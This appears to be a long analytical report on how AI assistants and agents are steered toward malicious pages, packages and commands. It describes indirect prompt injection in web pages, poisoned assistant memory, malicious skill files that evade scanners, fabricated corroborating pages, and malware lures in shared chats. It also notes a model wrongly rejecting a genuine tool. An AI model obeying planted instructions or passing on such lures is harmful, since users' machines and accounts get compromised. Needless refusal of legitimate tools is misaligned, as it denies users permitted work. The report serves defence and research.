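Neither Netcraft nor the reports on Podqi's study give figures for the same questions typed into an ordinary search engine, so they don't show whether an assistant exposes people to more malicious pages than the search results it draws on. Chen, Hong and colleagues did compare the two and found that assistants exposed people to far more, though the gap was partly due to how the researchers chose their examples.

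They typed 11,800 search terms into Google, saved the first 50 results for each, and picked out 1,000 sites that had got there by one of five established methods of manipulation. They then gave the same search terms to nine AI search products, three times each. The products kept the target site out of 99.78 percent of answers. Per 10,000 attempts, that works out roughly as follows:

| Stage | Attempts stopped | Attempts left |
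| --- | --- | --- |
| The product didn't search | 1,570 | 8,430 |
| The search didn't return the site | 8,278 | 152 |
| The final answer left the site out | 130 | 22 |

The researchers found all 1,000 sites through Google, so every site had already appeared in its results. If they had started with malicious sites that Perplexity had cited and looked for those on Google, Google might have looked almost as good. They also accepted sites as far down as Google's 50th result, where few people look. They counted a product as successful if it left out the target site, even if it cited a different malicious one.

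ChatGPT got a perfect score largely because it ran no search for 75.8 percent of the terms. In about three in ten of those cases it refused on safety grounds, and in the rest it misread the bare search term as a statement. Six hundred of the 1,000 test cases involved terms connected with illegal content, so we can learn little from them about a customer looking for a bank. The models tested, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5, are also now old.

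The most convincing result is that 98.16 percent of the products' rewritten queries no longer returned the manipulated site when the researchers put them into Google. Since the search engine was the same, the difference must come mostly from the wording. Many spam pages evidently rank well only for an exact phrase, and an assistant rarely searches for exactly what the user typed. A fake shop that matches many versions of a question would presumably still appear after rewriting more often than a page stuffed with unrelated popular terms.

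The researchers then built 450 test sites to see whether pages adapted to assistants would do better. They report that the two most effective adaptations doubled the rate of manipulation. Netcraft describes this as a doubling of the rate at which manipulated content reaches answers, but the experiment can't support that because the researchers told the assistants to look only at the test domain. The sites therefore competed with one another and not with genuine pages, and the reported percentages are each method's share of all the successes. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 refused to open any of the sites. The experiment shows that presentation affects which page an assistant picks, but not how often an adapted page would be picked over a genuine one.

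An older academic test found many more malicious links by starting from malicious sites themselves. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, took 100 sites from threat databases in late 2024 and had a model extract five keywords from each. They gave the keywords to seven search products, first as a list and then as a natural question. An answer was "high risk" if it cited a malicious site without warning the user or identifying the genuine site:

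| Product | High-risk answers to 100 keyword lists | High-risk answers to 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Search | 12 | 5 |
| Copilot | 14 | 11 |
| Doubao | 10 | 18 |
| Perplexity Pro | 26 | 18 |
| TextCortex | 34 | 29 |
| Kimi | 32 | 40 |
| Grok | 41 | 44 |

The researchers derived every query from a malicious page, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. They conclude that natural questions are generally safer, although this was true for four of the seven products and the total number of high-risk answers fell only from 169 to 165.

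Luo and colleagues also entered some of the malicious addresses on their own. ChatGPT gave a high-risk answer for 18 of 53 addresses that it had previously only listed among its sources, and Grok did so for 40 of 57. The researchers didn't ask whether the addresses were safe, but the results are still a reason not to paste a doubtful link into an assistant and take a favorable summary as a sign that the link is safe.

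### What makes a model trust a page

Some studies leave out the search and test only what the model does with the pages it receives. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models real search results in which fabricated pages replaced one or more of the genuine ones. The 44 questions covered health, finance, law and consumer technology, and an attack succeeded if the model recommended the product or service that the fabricated pages promoted.

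Hidden instructions succeeded in only 0.3 percent of cases on average, while several fabricated pages that agreed with one another and seemed to come from independent sources succeeded in 24.8 percent. The models had apparently become good at ignoring hidden commands but could still be misled by false evidence. Counting the sources that support a recommendation is therefore a poor check unless someone also checks that they are independent. Moving a fabricated page lower in the results made little difference.

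Across all the attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the promoted product, while GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8 percent of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 21.2 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4 percent. Yet in Podqi's test, Gemini was the safest of the three assistants. The two results can both be right, because Chen, Ren and colleagues made sure that every model received the fabricated pages, whereas the Gemini product may have filtered out many bad shops before they reached its model. A company that connects a Gemini model to a different search service can't assume it will have the same protection.

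A model that resists one kind of bad recommendation may still accept another. In a smaller test, the researchers asked about skill files, where accepting a recommendation leads to an install command. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted fabricated skills in 17 of 18 cases when several sources appeared to agree. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake, rejecting the genuine OpenClaw assistant in eight of ten cases that contained no attack.

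When an agent can make the payment, the user loses the last chance to notice a fake shop. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a test of nine models in 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37 percent of the runs, and only Claude Opus never did.

### The trade in recommendations

Businesses already pay to appear in assistants' answers, mostly to promote ordinary products. Tang, Wang and colleagues (*GEOHunter*, 2026) mapped one such operation on three Chinese publishing platforms. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial vendor, then used the accounts that published them to find other accounts posting about the same clients. They analyzed 1,985 accounts and inferred that these had published 466,357 promotional articles. The accounts posed as news outlets or experts, though those on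 the video platform Bilibili had a median of nine followers.

The researchers then asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, questions that the network had targeted. Between 4.5 and 20 percent of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve came from the network. The lower figure includes only pages by the network's known accounts, while the upper one includes any page that names its client, and so some genuine coverage. Across eight of the assistants, 52 percent of answers named the client and 68 percent named a leading brand in the same category.

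These rates apply to questions that somebody had paid to influence, and the clients might have appeared in some answers anyway. One example is a clearer sign of copying. When asked three times to rank makers of racing bicycles, Baidu's Wenxin assistant twice described "one king and four queens", with a client of the network as the king. The same phrase appeared in the titles of 254 Bilibili articles from 107 accounts.

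Tang and colleagues studied advertising, not malware, and 96 percent of the articles for lesser-known clients promoted ordinary goods and services. But the method also works for products that don't exist. In March 2026 China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a vendor getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) describes a similar experiment by the marketing agency Fractl, in which models recommended a fictional company in up to 100 percent of test runs. About half of the suggested brands changed when Fractl asked the same question twice, so one answer that leaves out a bad seller is weak evidence that the assistant will leave it out next time.

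Filtering out manipulated text is difficult because much of it resembles ordinary persuasive writing. *GEO-Bench* (2026) tested whether a language model could recognize pages rewritten with different methods to rank higher. At a setting that wrongly flagged 6 percent of the original pages, the model caught about three-quarters of the pages rewritten with two of the methods, but only 10 percent of those rewritten with another.

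In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) point to a more basic difficulty: models favor text that closely matches the user's question, and such a match is considered good practice in conventional search optimization. To tell an honest shop's description from a false one, a filter might have to check whether the claims are true. If a shop claims to be official, that claim can be checked, because the brand's owner knows which domains belong to it.

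## Hidden instructions that change recommendations

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text contains an instruction, such as to favor one company or add a link, and the assistant follows it instead of treating the text only as information. A fake shop, by contrast, gets into an assistant's answer by making false claims about itself, which the assistant repeats.

A misleading page about boots mostly affects answers about boots, and anyone can compare its claims with other sources. An instruction to an AI system doesn't have to be relevant to the user's question or contain a believable claim. For example, an instruction on a gardening page can put a fake account warning into the page's summary. But honest pages seldom tell an AI system what to write, so these instructions should be easier to recognize than misleading claims.

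Chen, Ren and colleagues found that models almost always ignore instructions planted in search results, but the coding agents that Spira and colleagues tested followed instructions planted in a repository far more often. One likely reason is that repositories normally contain instructions for installing and running the software, so an agent has good reason to follow some of them. The problem is greater with an assistant's saved memory and an agent's skill files, because both exist to guide what the assistant does.

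### Instructions saved in memory

Many assistants keep notes about users between conversations, such as their job or preferred writing style. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were trying to add themselves to these notes through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in. In the cases Microsoft found, the request was to summarize the page and to treat the company as a reliable source from then on.

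The text arrives as the user's own message, so strictly speaking this isn't indirect prompt injection. That also makes it harder to stop, because training a model to ignore commands in web pages doesn't help when the command appears to come from the user, whom the assistant should obey. Hidden text in a document or web page can also alter memory. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) describes an earlier attack of this kind, in which an assistant stored a false fact about its user, which resurfaced later.

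Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts ("over 50" in Microsoft's introduction) from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipe sites. Most of the published examples were instructions to treat the company as an authority. The most aggressive ones included whole passages of sales copy for the assistant to save. One of the companies sold security products, and one prompt promoted a domain easily confused with a well-known site. Search Engine Journal reports that Microsoft traced the technique to public tools, including an npm package and a website that generates the links, and that the tools' makers promise to build "presence in AI memory".

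These figures count attempts. Microsoft demonstrates the technique with a fictional website, which then appears in an assistant's memory as a trusted source, but it doesn't say whether any of the 50 real prompts had the same effect. It also doesn't report how many people clicked the links or show that anyone later received a different recommendation. Its account of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical. Microsoft says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behavior previously reported in Copilot.

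By then, OpenAI had known for most of a year that links to ChatGPT could contain injected prompts. According to the timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), the security company reported the problem on April 15, 2025, and OpenAI said on April 30 that all users had a fix. Six days later, Tenable found that the problem persisted, and OpenAI was still working on it in June.

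A successful attempt can affect later conversations because the assistant gives its saved notes to the model again. The effect "persists as long as the memory does", according to *MEMORY Wins All*. By the time of a later conversation, the user may have forgotten the original page, and the model receives the note as trusted information about what the user wants.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a set of tests for poisoned agent memory, traced how long such text can remain. In Letta, a system that gives agents a memory, an instruction saved during the first session was still at the top of the memory list before the twentieth. Another system, Memora, searched its memory and found 12 facts. None was the poisoned record, but one linked to it, so Memora gave the model that record too. Anyone checking only the search results would have missed it. These traces show that the text reached the model again, but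 not that the model followed it each time.

Microsoft advises users to look through their saved memories and delete any they don't recognize. This is sensible, but a note that praises an accounting service may look like something the user once said. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to justify a suspicious recommendation and provide references. The references may help, but the explanation is less useful because the same poisoned memory can influence it.

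Companies can search their email, chat and web records for links that open an assistant with a prompt about remembering or trusting a source. Microsoft provides such searches for its own security products. The results can show who received or clicked a link, but somebody still has to check whether the assistant saved anything.

### Links planted in a summary

An instruction in a web page can do harm without being saved to the assistant's memory. *ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso on May 29, 2026, describes how the company got ChatGPT to display phishing links while summarizing ordinary pages.

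The researchers added instructions to the description page of a GitHub project, opened it in Firefox, and used the browser's option to summarize the page with ChatGPT. ChatGPT summarized the project normally, then added a fake notice about the user's account that linked to a site the researchers had chosen. They got the same result with a page on their own website, so the problem wasn't specific to GitHub. Permiso doesn't blame Firefox either, since the browser only passes the page's content to ChatGPT.

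The attack worked because the model followed the page's instructions and ChatGPT's interface displayed the result as if it were part of the assistant's own answer. Links were clickable, and nothing marked them as coming from the page. The interface also automatically loaded images from outside servers, which revealed to each server's owner the user's IP address, the type of browser and when ChatGPT had produced the answer.

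In another version, the image was a QR code. A user who scans it opens the attacker's address on a phone, where the computer's blocklists and password manager can't check it. OpenAI could reduce the danger without making the model immune to hidden instructions, because displaying the attacker's links and images is a separate failure from following the instructions. For example, the company could label links that came from the page and stop loading images from unknown servers.

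Permiso had shown a similar attack on Microsoft Copilot in March, using an email instead of a web page, according to The Hacker News (2026). Using a web page avoids the mail filter that might have caught the attack, but the user still has to open the page and ask for a summary.

Permiso's demonstrations show that the attack worked, but Permiso doesn't report how many attempts it took, which model ChatGPT was using, or any real victims. Their success is compatible with Chen, Ren and colleagues' finding that hidden instructions rarely work, because a demonstration has to succeed only once. The user in Permiso's demonstrations had also asked about the attacker's page itself, whereas in Chen, Ren and colleagues' study the page was one of several search results.

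OpenAI's response was confusing. Permiso submitted its report on April 29 through Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for companies. The next day OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the problem because the report lacked detail. On May 1 Permiso sent a fuller version, which OpenAI first classified as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso asked for clarification on May 7 and published its findings three weeks later.

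The "duplicate" label suggests that somebody else had already reported the problem to OpenAI, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI intended to fix it. On May 31, eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* concluded from the timeline that there was apparently no fix yet. VPN Central's *ChatGPhish Attack Turns Web Pages Into Phishing Payloads Inside ChatGPT Summaries* mentions Lockdown Mode, a protective setting that OpenAI introduced in February, as a partial defense, but notes that this doesn't confirm a fix for the attack. As of December 2026 there still seems to be no reliable report that OpenAI has fixed the problem, though it may have done so quietly.

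Other companies have treated comparable problems as ordinary vulnerabilities. The Hacker News describes one in BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent. Hidden instructions in an article produced a summary that persuaded users to approve an authorization request. Version 0.32.0 fixed the flaw.

eWeek advises readers to avoid having ChatGPT summarize web pages, or to do so only with trusted sites. Few people who find the feature useful will follow that advice, and a trusted site such as GitHub can carry text written by strangers. Its other suggestion is more practical: treat links, images and QR codes in a summary as untrusted unless you can verify the source. Someone who sees an account warning in a summary can ignore its link and open the account settings directly.

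### Skill files that choose the package

A developer installs a skill file to tell an assistant what to do, so the file has an authority that a web page lacks. Eriksen traced one nonexistent package to errors in skill files written by a model. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when somebody deliberately misleads an assistant this way.

In one scenario, an attacker controls a package and publishes a skill file that appears to give ordinary programming guidance. A developer installs the file and later asks the agent for harmless code. The skill makes the agent more likely to use the attacker's package. Unlike a slopsquatter, this attacker chooses the package's name, and the file can influence the agent while it stays installed.

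The researchers tested five open models on Python tasks from the prompts that Spracklen and colleagues had assembled. They selected tasks related to requests, a popular package for fetching web pages, and tried to get the models to use a made-up package instead. They set aside 10 percent of the tasks for the final test. Their measure was:

Targeted rate = answers that import, install or list the attacker's package ÷ all answers

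They compared a skill that simply told the model to use the package with one that software had repeatedly revised to make it more persuasive. The table gives the targeted rates for tasks based on packages and questions that were popular over all years:

| Model | Synthetic tasks, simple instruction | Synthetic tasks, revised skill | Stack Overflow, simple instruction | Stack Overflow, revised skill |
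| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-mini | 11.7% | 35.1% | 12.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1% | 78.6% | 1.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 66.7% | 89.7% | 27.3% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 61.3% | 93.5% | 21.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 87.5% | 100.0% | 27.6% | 62.1% |

On these synthetic tasks, the largest Qwen model named no nonexistent packages when given a harmless skill, but it named the attacker's package every time when given the revised malicious skill. Larger models generally invent fewer packages, yet the largest was the easiest to steer in this test, probably because better models follow instructions more reliably, including bad ones. A low rate of invented names is therefore no evidence that a model will resist a malicious skill.

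The exact percentages matter less than the overall pattern. The 93.5 percent, for example, matches 29 successes in 31 tasks, and the 100 percent probably comes from about as few tasks. The researchers also switched off the parts of their method that rewarded a natural and inconspicuous skill, to find the upper limit of the models' vulnerability. An attacker whose skill also had to get past a careful reader might succeed less often.

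The attack had some limits in other tests. When the researchers removed the package's name from the skill or obscured it heavily, the targeted rate fell to zero in every model, though milder disguises had little effect. A longer skill usually weakened the attack. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's rate fell from 93.5 percent with a short file to 58.1 percent with a medium one, but the largest model's rate stayed at 100 percent.

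A skill revised for one model often worked on others, particularly within the Qwen family, so using a different model from the one the attacker targeted is a poor defense.

Liu and colleagues then gave the malicious skills to tools that are supposed to find them:

| Kind of check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed rules and patterns (three tools) | Two found nothing, and one reported a low risk |
| Language models or agents that assess the skill (four tools) | One detected the skills, and three missed them |
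| Running the skill in an isolated environment (one tool) | Detected all the skills |

The first group's poor results are unsurprising, because these tools look for signs such as stolen passwords or dangerous commands, and a malicious skill of this kind may contain only a preference for one package. Two tools did detect the skills, but after the researchers adapted a skill to them, one reported no problem and the other, Permiso's SandyClaw, lowered its verdict from malicious to suspicious. With the adapted skill, the attacker's package still appeared in 65.5 percent of answers, down from 89.7 percent.

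The comparison also included no harmless skills. A tool that flagged every file would have received a perfect score, so the results don't show whether developers could use the successful tools without constant false alarms.

Liu and colleagues did not test closed commercial agents or follow the attack through to an installation, and all five models they tested are old. A newer agent might look up the package, notice that it has no history and refuse to use it, or it might follow the skill more faithfully. The study shows that a skill can control a model's choice of package, but not how many of those choices would get past a current product's other checks.

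The number of malicious skills of this kind is also unclear. The Hacker News reports an audit of 3,984 skills from two marketplaces, in which 534, or 13.4 percent, had at least one critical security issue. Those issues included malware and prompt injection, but also passwords and keys that authors had accidentally left exposed, so the figure is not a rate of malicious skills. The article gives no separate count of skills that steer an agent toward a package. It also describes a skill that looks harmless when a user installs it but lets an attacker influence the agent later, which a scan at installation can't rule out.

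### Where marketing ends

Microsoft says that the companies behind the "Summarize with AI" prompts were all real businesses, not hackers or scammers. It still calls what they did an attack and classifies it under "memory poisoning" in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems.

The memory prompts go further than other kinds of promotion because they change a private record in the user's name. The user agreed to a summary, and the button's label didn't mention a lasting preference. A company may praise itself on its own website, and a button that only requests a summary is no more objectionable than one for sharing an article. Even the paid articles that Tang and colleagues studied reach an assistant as pages among other pages.

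The button gives people no reason to check the link for a prompt or the assistant for a new memory. A company would therefore have a weak defense if it said it hid nothing because the link contains the full prompt and the user can delete the memory later. Microsoft compares the practice to adware, which also persists and promotes products without informed consent.

Whether users consented is a better test of an attack than whether the company is real. If a shop openly asks customers to save it as a favorite in their assistant and they agree, that isn't an attack. Similarly, a software company can publish a skill that tells agents to use its own package, as long as developers know who wrote the skill and what it does. The text of that skill may closely resemble a malicious one, which helps explain why scanners have trouble telling them apart. Doing so would require checking who controls the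 package and whether its code matches the skill's description.

The harm a hidden preference causes depends on what the assistant recommends. A biased choice of invoicing software may cost a business some money, but several of the prompts Microsoft found promoted health or financial sites, where bad advice can do more damage. Microsoft also warns that an assistant told to trust a website may trust the comments strangers post there too. It didn't test this, but if it happens, an honest company's promotion could lead the assistant to trust an attacker's comments.

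An assistant usually can't tell whether a prompt came from a marketer or a criminal, but it doesn't need to if it asks the user before saving any preference that arrived through a link. Asking would do little harm to a company whose customers want the assistant to remember it.

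## Harmful commands presented as an assistant's advice

Commands are especially risky for an assistant to recommend because they take effect as soon as the user presses Return. Somebody who opens a fake login page can still notice the mistake before typing a password, but a command running with the user's permissions can delete files or send data out immediately. Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Secure or Suspect?* that mistakes in commands therefore have more direct consequences than mistakes in program code.

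A pasted command can also avoid the warnings that people get when they open a downloaded file. On a Mac, the browser normally marks each file it downloads so that macOS checks the file before running it. The usual command-line download tool doesn't add that mark, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *How online search and AI can install malware*. On Windows, too, a pasted command can fetch malware without the browser's standard checks, according to Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning*.

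### The disk-space conversations

On December 5, 2025, the security company Huntress investigated an alert about a Mac infected with AMOS, a program that steals passwords. The user had searched Google for a way to clear disk space. Two links near the top of the results led to conversations with ChatGPT and with Grok, the assistant from xAI. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* reconstructs what happened next:

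1. The user opened the ChatGPT conversation, which was on OpenAI's real website and gave tidy, numbered steps for a cleanup.
2. The user copied a command from those steps into Terminal, the Mac's command window.
3. The command fetched a script from the attacker's server and ran it.
4. The script asked for the Mac's password and used it to get administrator rights.
5. It installed AMOS, which can collect saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets, and set it to start again with the computer.

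Huntress got similar results with several other wordings of the search, but doesn't say how many people ran the command. It attributes the links' position to manipulated search rankings, though they were more likely advertisements. The Eclectic Light Company repeated the search and found the ChatGPT link among the sponsored results, and The Hacker News (2026) also describes the campaign as advertising. Huntress itself writes that the links appeared above the unpaid results. Google stopped showing the links while the Eclectic Light Company was preparing its article.

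### What the model did

ChatGPT had produced the advice in the attacker's session, not the victim's. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* describes how attackers prepared a similar conversation, a guide to installing OpenAI's Atlas browser. They used carefully written prompts to get the guide, then removed the earlier dialogue before sharing it, so visitors didn't see the requests behind the answer. Kaspersky doesn't publish those requests, so we don't know whether the model composed the harmful steps or repeated text that the attackers had supplied. Either way, the conversation is poor evidence of what ChatGPT would tell an ordinary user. When Kaspersky asked ChatGPT whether to follow the instructions, ChatGPT answered that they were unsafe.

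OpenAI's real domain made the guide look trustworthy. A label above the Atlas guide accurately identified it as a copy of a conversation with an anonymous user, but visitors couldn't tell from the label that the user might have removed parts of the conversation. The advertisement reached people who already had the problem the guide supposedly solved. The same command would have worked on an unknown website, but fewer people would have seen it or trusted it.

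Huntress calls the technique "AI poisoning", which is misleading because nobody altered the model or its sources. Kaspersky's comparison with malicious files on Dropbox and Google Docs is more accurate, and it helps show where to fix the problem. A model that declined to write suspicious commands would make attacks harder, but the company that runs the sharing feature can also check what people publish for such commands, and the advertising company can refuse to promote them.

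### Later campaigns and the companies' responses

Attackers soon used other assistants' websites in the same way. From April 8 to June 14, 2026, Trend Micro tracked a group that advertised fake downloads of AI programming tools. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* reports that the group first put its pages on a free hosting service, then moved in May to shared conversations on Anthropic's claude.ai. By the end, all the activity Trend Micro observed was on claude.ai, a domain that could not be blocked without also blocking Claude.

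Trend Micro reports more than 2,000 victims, but its figures for the campaign's six waves are counts of "traffic hits", 2,530 in all. Somebody who reached the page may not have run the command. About 626 of the hits were on shared Claude conversations.

At least one person ran a command from a shared Claude conversation. Huntress' *How a Google Search for Claude Led to MacSync* describes a user who searched for how to install Claude on a Mac and clicked an advertisement. The attacker had chosen "Apple Support" as the display name, so the guide in the conversation appeared to come from Apple and Anthropic together.

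Other pages on assistants' websites led to a harmful download instead of a command. In June 2026 Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team published *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected*, a warning about a shared ChatGPT page that imitated an outage notice and gave visitors instructions to install a desktop app. In July, according to Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface*, a fake Claude download page affected more than 29 organizations. The attacker had built it as an Artifact, a small page that Claude generates and a user can publish. Anthropic labels the content of such pages as "user-generated and unverified".

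In September attackers used a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with their own instructions and publishes on OpenAI's site. They named it "Plus 5.6" to make it look like an official model and advertised it to people searching for ChatGPT. Keverenge (2026) explains in *Real ChatGPT pages are being abused to deliver malware* that the GPT gave essentially the same reply to anything people typed, telling them that ChatGPT was having problems and that they should use a "backup domain".

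This time an assistant did deliver the lure in the victim's own session, because its builder had told it to. The assistant gave only a link, and the command was on the linked page, a fake security check that told visitors to paste some text to prove they were human. Security researchers call this trick ClickFix. The command installed a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker search the computer's files and use its camera and microphone.

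*Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* (Palmer, 2026) reports at least 40 infections related to the campaign. *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (Zorz, 2026) explains that Huntress traced at least 40 incidents to the fake security check and confirmed that two of them came through a custom GPT. The other victims may have reached the page some other way, so the total shouldn't be read as a count of the custom GPT's victims.

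The AI companies have mostly responded by removing content after somebody reports it:

- Anthropic banned the accounts that Trend Micro had reported, disabled their shared conversations, and said it was adding protections to the sharing feature. Trend Micro doesn't describe these protections.
- The fake Claude download page was gone by July 22, but Huntress kept seeing incidents from the site it had linked to through August.
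- OpenAI removed the first custom GPT on September 25, and researchers found another two days later. When Zorz checked the second one, it was still online but no longer led to the malicious page.

An attacker can evidently replace a page faster than researchers can report it. Trend Micro suggests that Anthropic look for shared conversations that contain terminal commands or download instructions and receive visitors from paid advertisements. This combination seems a good one because many honest conversations contain commands, but few people would pay to advertise them.

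Since March 2026, macOS has been able to block a paste into Terminal and warn the user that scammers often offer such instructions through websites, "chat agents" and other channels, as MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026) reports. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* explains that the warning appears if the user doesn't regularly use Terminal and copied the text from somewhere like a website, chat agent or email app. The warning can therefore appear even when attackers have made a website look trustworthy.

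The user can still click "Paste Anyway", although macOS also blocks commands and scripts that contain malware it recognizes. Programmers may never see the general warning because they use Terminal often, and most of the traffic in the campaign Trend Micro studied came from advertisements for programming tools. That campaign began after Apple introduced the warning, so the attackers evidently still thought Mac users were worth targeting.

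### Commands that models write themselves

A model can also write a harmful command without an attacker steering the conversation, most simply by putting an invented package name into an install command. Haque and colleagues measured this for Go, a language whose packages are named by web address. They tested five sizes of the open model Qwen, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, along with compressed versions, which store each parameter less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

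On questions from Stack Overflow, the smallest model invented 40.6 percent of the packages in its commands. Moderate compression raised this to 43.0 percent. On a set of short programming exercises, the strongest compression raised the same model's rate from 53.6 to 98.8 percent. But with the strongest compression, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate on Stack Overflow questions fell from 34.0 to 10.2 percent. The researchers don't explain this large exception to their conclusion that compression consistently makes models invent more packages.

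These rates don't measure how many names an attacker could claim. Haque and colleagues counted a package as invented if its address didn't respond, and many of the failures were malformed addresses or addresses on the Go project's own domain, where strangers can't publish. The exercises came from a set written for Python, and many probably needed no outside package. Still, someone running a small, heavily compressed model on a laptop should expect far more bad install commands than Churilov's results for large models suggest.

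Larger models have a related weakness when the wrong name comes from the user, who may have found it in old documentation or another assistant's answer. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 impossible programming requests, including requests to use packages that don't exist. DeepSeek V3.2 accepted the false name in all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. In one answer it supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip for a package that nobody had published. Yet the same model invented under 5 percent of the packages it named in Churilov's test, so a model that seldom makes up a name may still write a command for almost any plausible name it receives.

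The models noticed misspellings of real package names 86 percent of the time, but they accepted fictional, correctly spelled names 94 percent of the time. Across all the impossible requests, 66 percent of the bad answers contained no warning. Some of the others included a warning that the package might not exist but gave the code anyway. Dasu and colleagues rightly counted these as failures, because a person in a hurry may copy the command without reading the warning.

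*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports a better result from a coding model running on a local machine. When asked to install ten fabricated packages, the model proposed the exact name only once. But in two other cases it shortened the name to a different invented one, so avoiding the exact name didn't always make the answer safe. Ten prompts and one model are too few to outweigh Dasu and colleagues' results. In neither study could the model use a web search in its answer, though a current assistant might discover that way that the package is missing.

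There is less evidence that ordinary assistants repeat harmful commands from pages they have read. In the campaigns that Huntress and Trend Micro investigated, people opened the malicious page themselves. The closest evidence comes from agents. In Spira and colleagues' tests, agents followed instructions planted in a repository, and in Eriksen's case they followed mistaken instructions in skill files. An agent with terminal access may run such a command without showing it to the user as advice.

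### What to check before running a command

Several features of a command are reasons to stop, though most of them also occur in honest instructions:

| Feature | Why it is risky | How often honest instructions have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It downloads code and runs it at once | Nobody can read the code before it runs | Often, in official installers |
| Part of it is encoded or unreadable | The text can hide an address or further instructions | Rarely |
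| It asks for a password or administrator rights | The code can then change the whole computer | Often, when installing system software |
| It adds an exception to the antivirus program | Later malware may go unnoticed | Rarely |

For a person who can't read commands, the most useful warning sign is encoded text. Somebody who writes a guide for beginners has little reason to hide a web address, and the attacker in the disk-space case used encoding to hide one. A command that downloads and runs code needs more judgment. Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) warns against running such commands from random pages, even on seemingly legitimate domains. This advice is more practical than Zorz's, which is that no legitimate website will ever ask people to paste anything into a terminal, because many software makers do ask this. But a request to paste a command to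 prove that you are human is always an attack.

The command should also fit the task. Deleting old files doesn't require a program from an unfamiliar server. The reader should treat a guide in a shared conversation as a stranger's post and look for the same instructions on the software maker's site, without clicking an advertisement to get there.

A fake password request can alert the user to the attack, but only after the script has started running. In the disk-space case, the Eclectic Light Company noticed that the request was worded differently from the real one and showed the password as the user typed it, whereas Terminal normally shows nothing. Closing the window at that point may keep the attacker from getting administrator rights, but the script could already have read the user's files.

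Kaspersky suggests pasting a suspicious command into a chat with an assistant and asking what it does and whether it is dangerous. It is better to ask in a new conversation, with an assistant that can't run commands. A warning is a good reason not to run the command, but reassurance is less reliable. If the command downloads a script, the assistant may see only the script's address, and the server's owner can change the script at any time.

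An assistant should apply the same checks to commands it is about to recommend or run. It can decode hidden text without running it, and download a script as a file to read before running it. If the assistant can't find out what the code does or who published it, it shouldn't present the command as ready to use, and an agent shouldn't run it.

None of this catches a slopsquatted package, because its install command is short, readable and unencoded, and looks exactly like the command for a genuine package. The assistant therefore has to check the package itself.

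## Deciding how much checking a recommendation needs

Before an assistant recommends a package, website or command, it needs to know whether the identifier exists, whether it is the thing the user meant, and whether it is safe. A good answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others:

| Identifier | Exists | What the user meant | Safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An invented package name that nobody has registered | No | No | Nothing to install |
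| huggingface-cli, after Lanyado uploaded an empty package | Yes | No | Yes |
| One of the malicious look-alikes on PyPI in 2017 | Yes | No | No |
| A popular package after an attacker has taken over its publisher's account | Yes | Yes | No |

A registry lookup quickly shows whether a package exists. To tell whether it is the package the user meant, the assistant has to understand the request and usually know who maintains the genuine project. Safety is the hardest to establish because somebody would have to inspect the code, and the owner of a web page or remote script can change it after the inspection.

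The assistant's confidence in a recommendation should depend on how much it has established about it. It is well calibrated if about 99 percent of the recommendations it makes with 99 percent confidence turn out to be right. The wording of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is right, since models present invented names as confidently as real ones. A command set out ready to copy looks like a confident recommendation, even with a cautious sentence above it.

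### Weighing the risk against the benefit

Checking can't remove all the risk, so the assistant needs a rule for deciding when a recommendation is good enough. A simple rule is to recommend an identifier only if:

chance of harm × cost of the harm < benefit of answering

Dividing the benefit by the cost gives the highest acceptable chance of harm. The amounts in this table are only illustrations:

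| Recommendation | Benefit if it is right | Cost if it is malicious | Highest acceptable chance of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An article to read | $1 | $5 | 20% |
| A bank's login page | $1 | $2,000 | 0.05% |
| An install command on a work computer | $20 | $50,000 | 0.04% |

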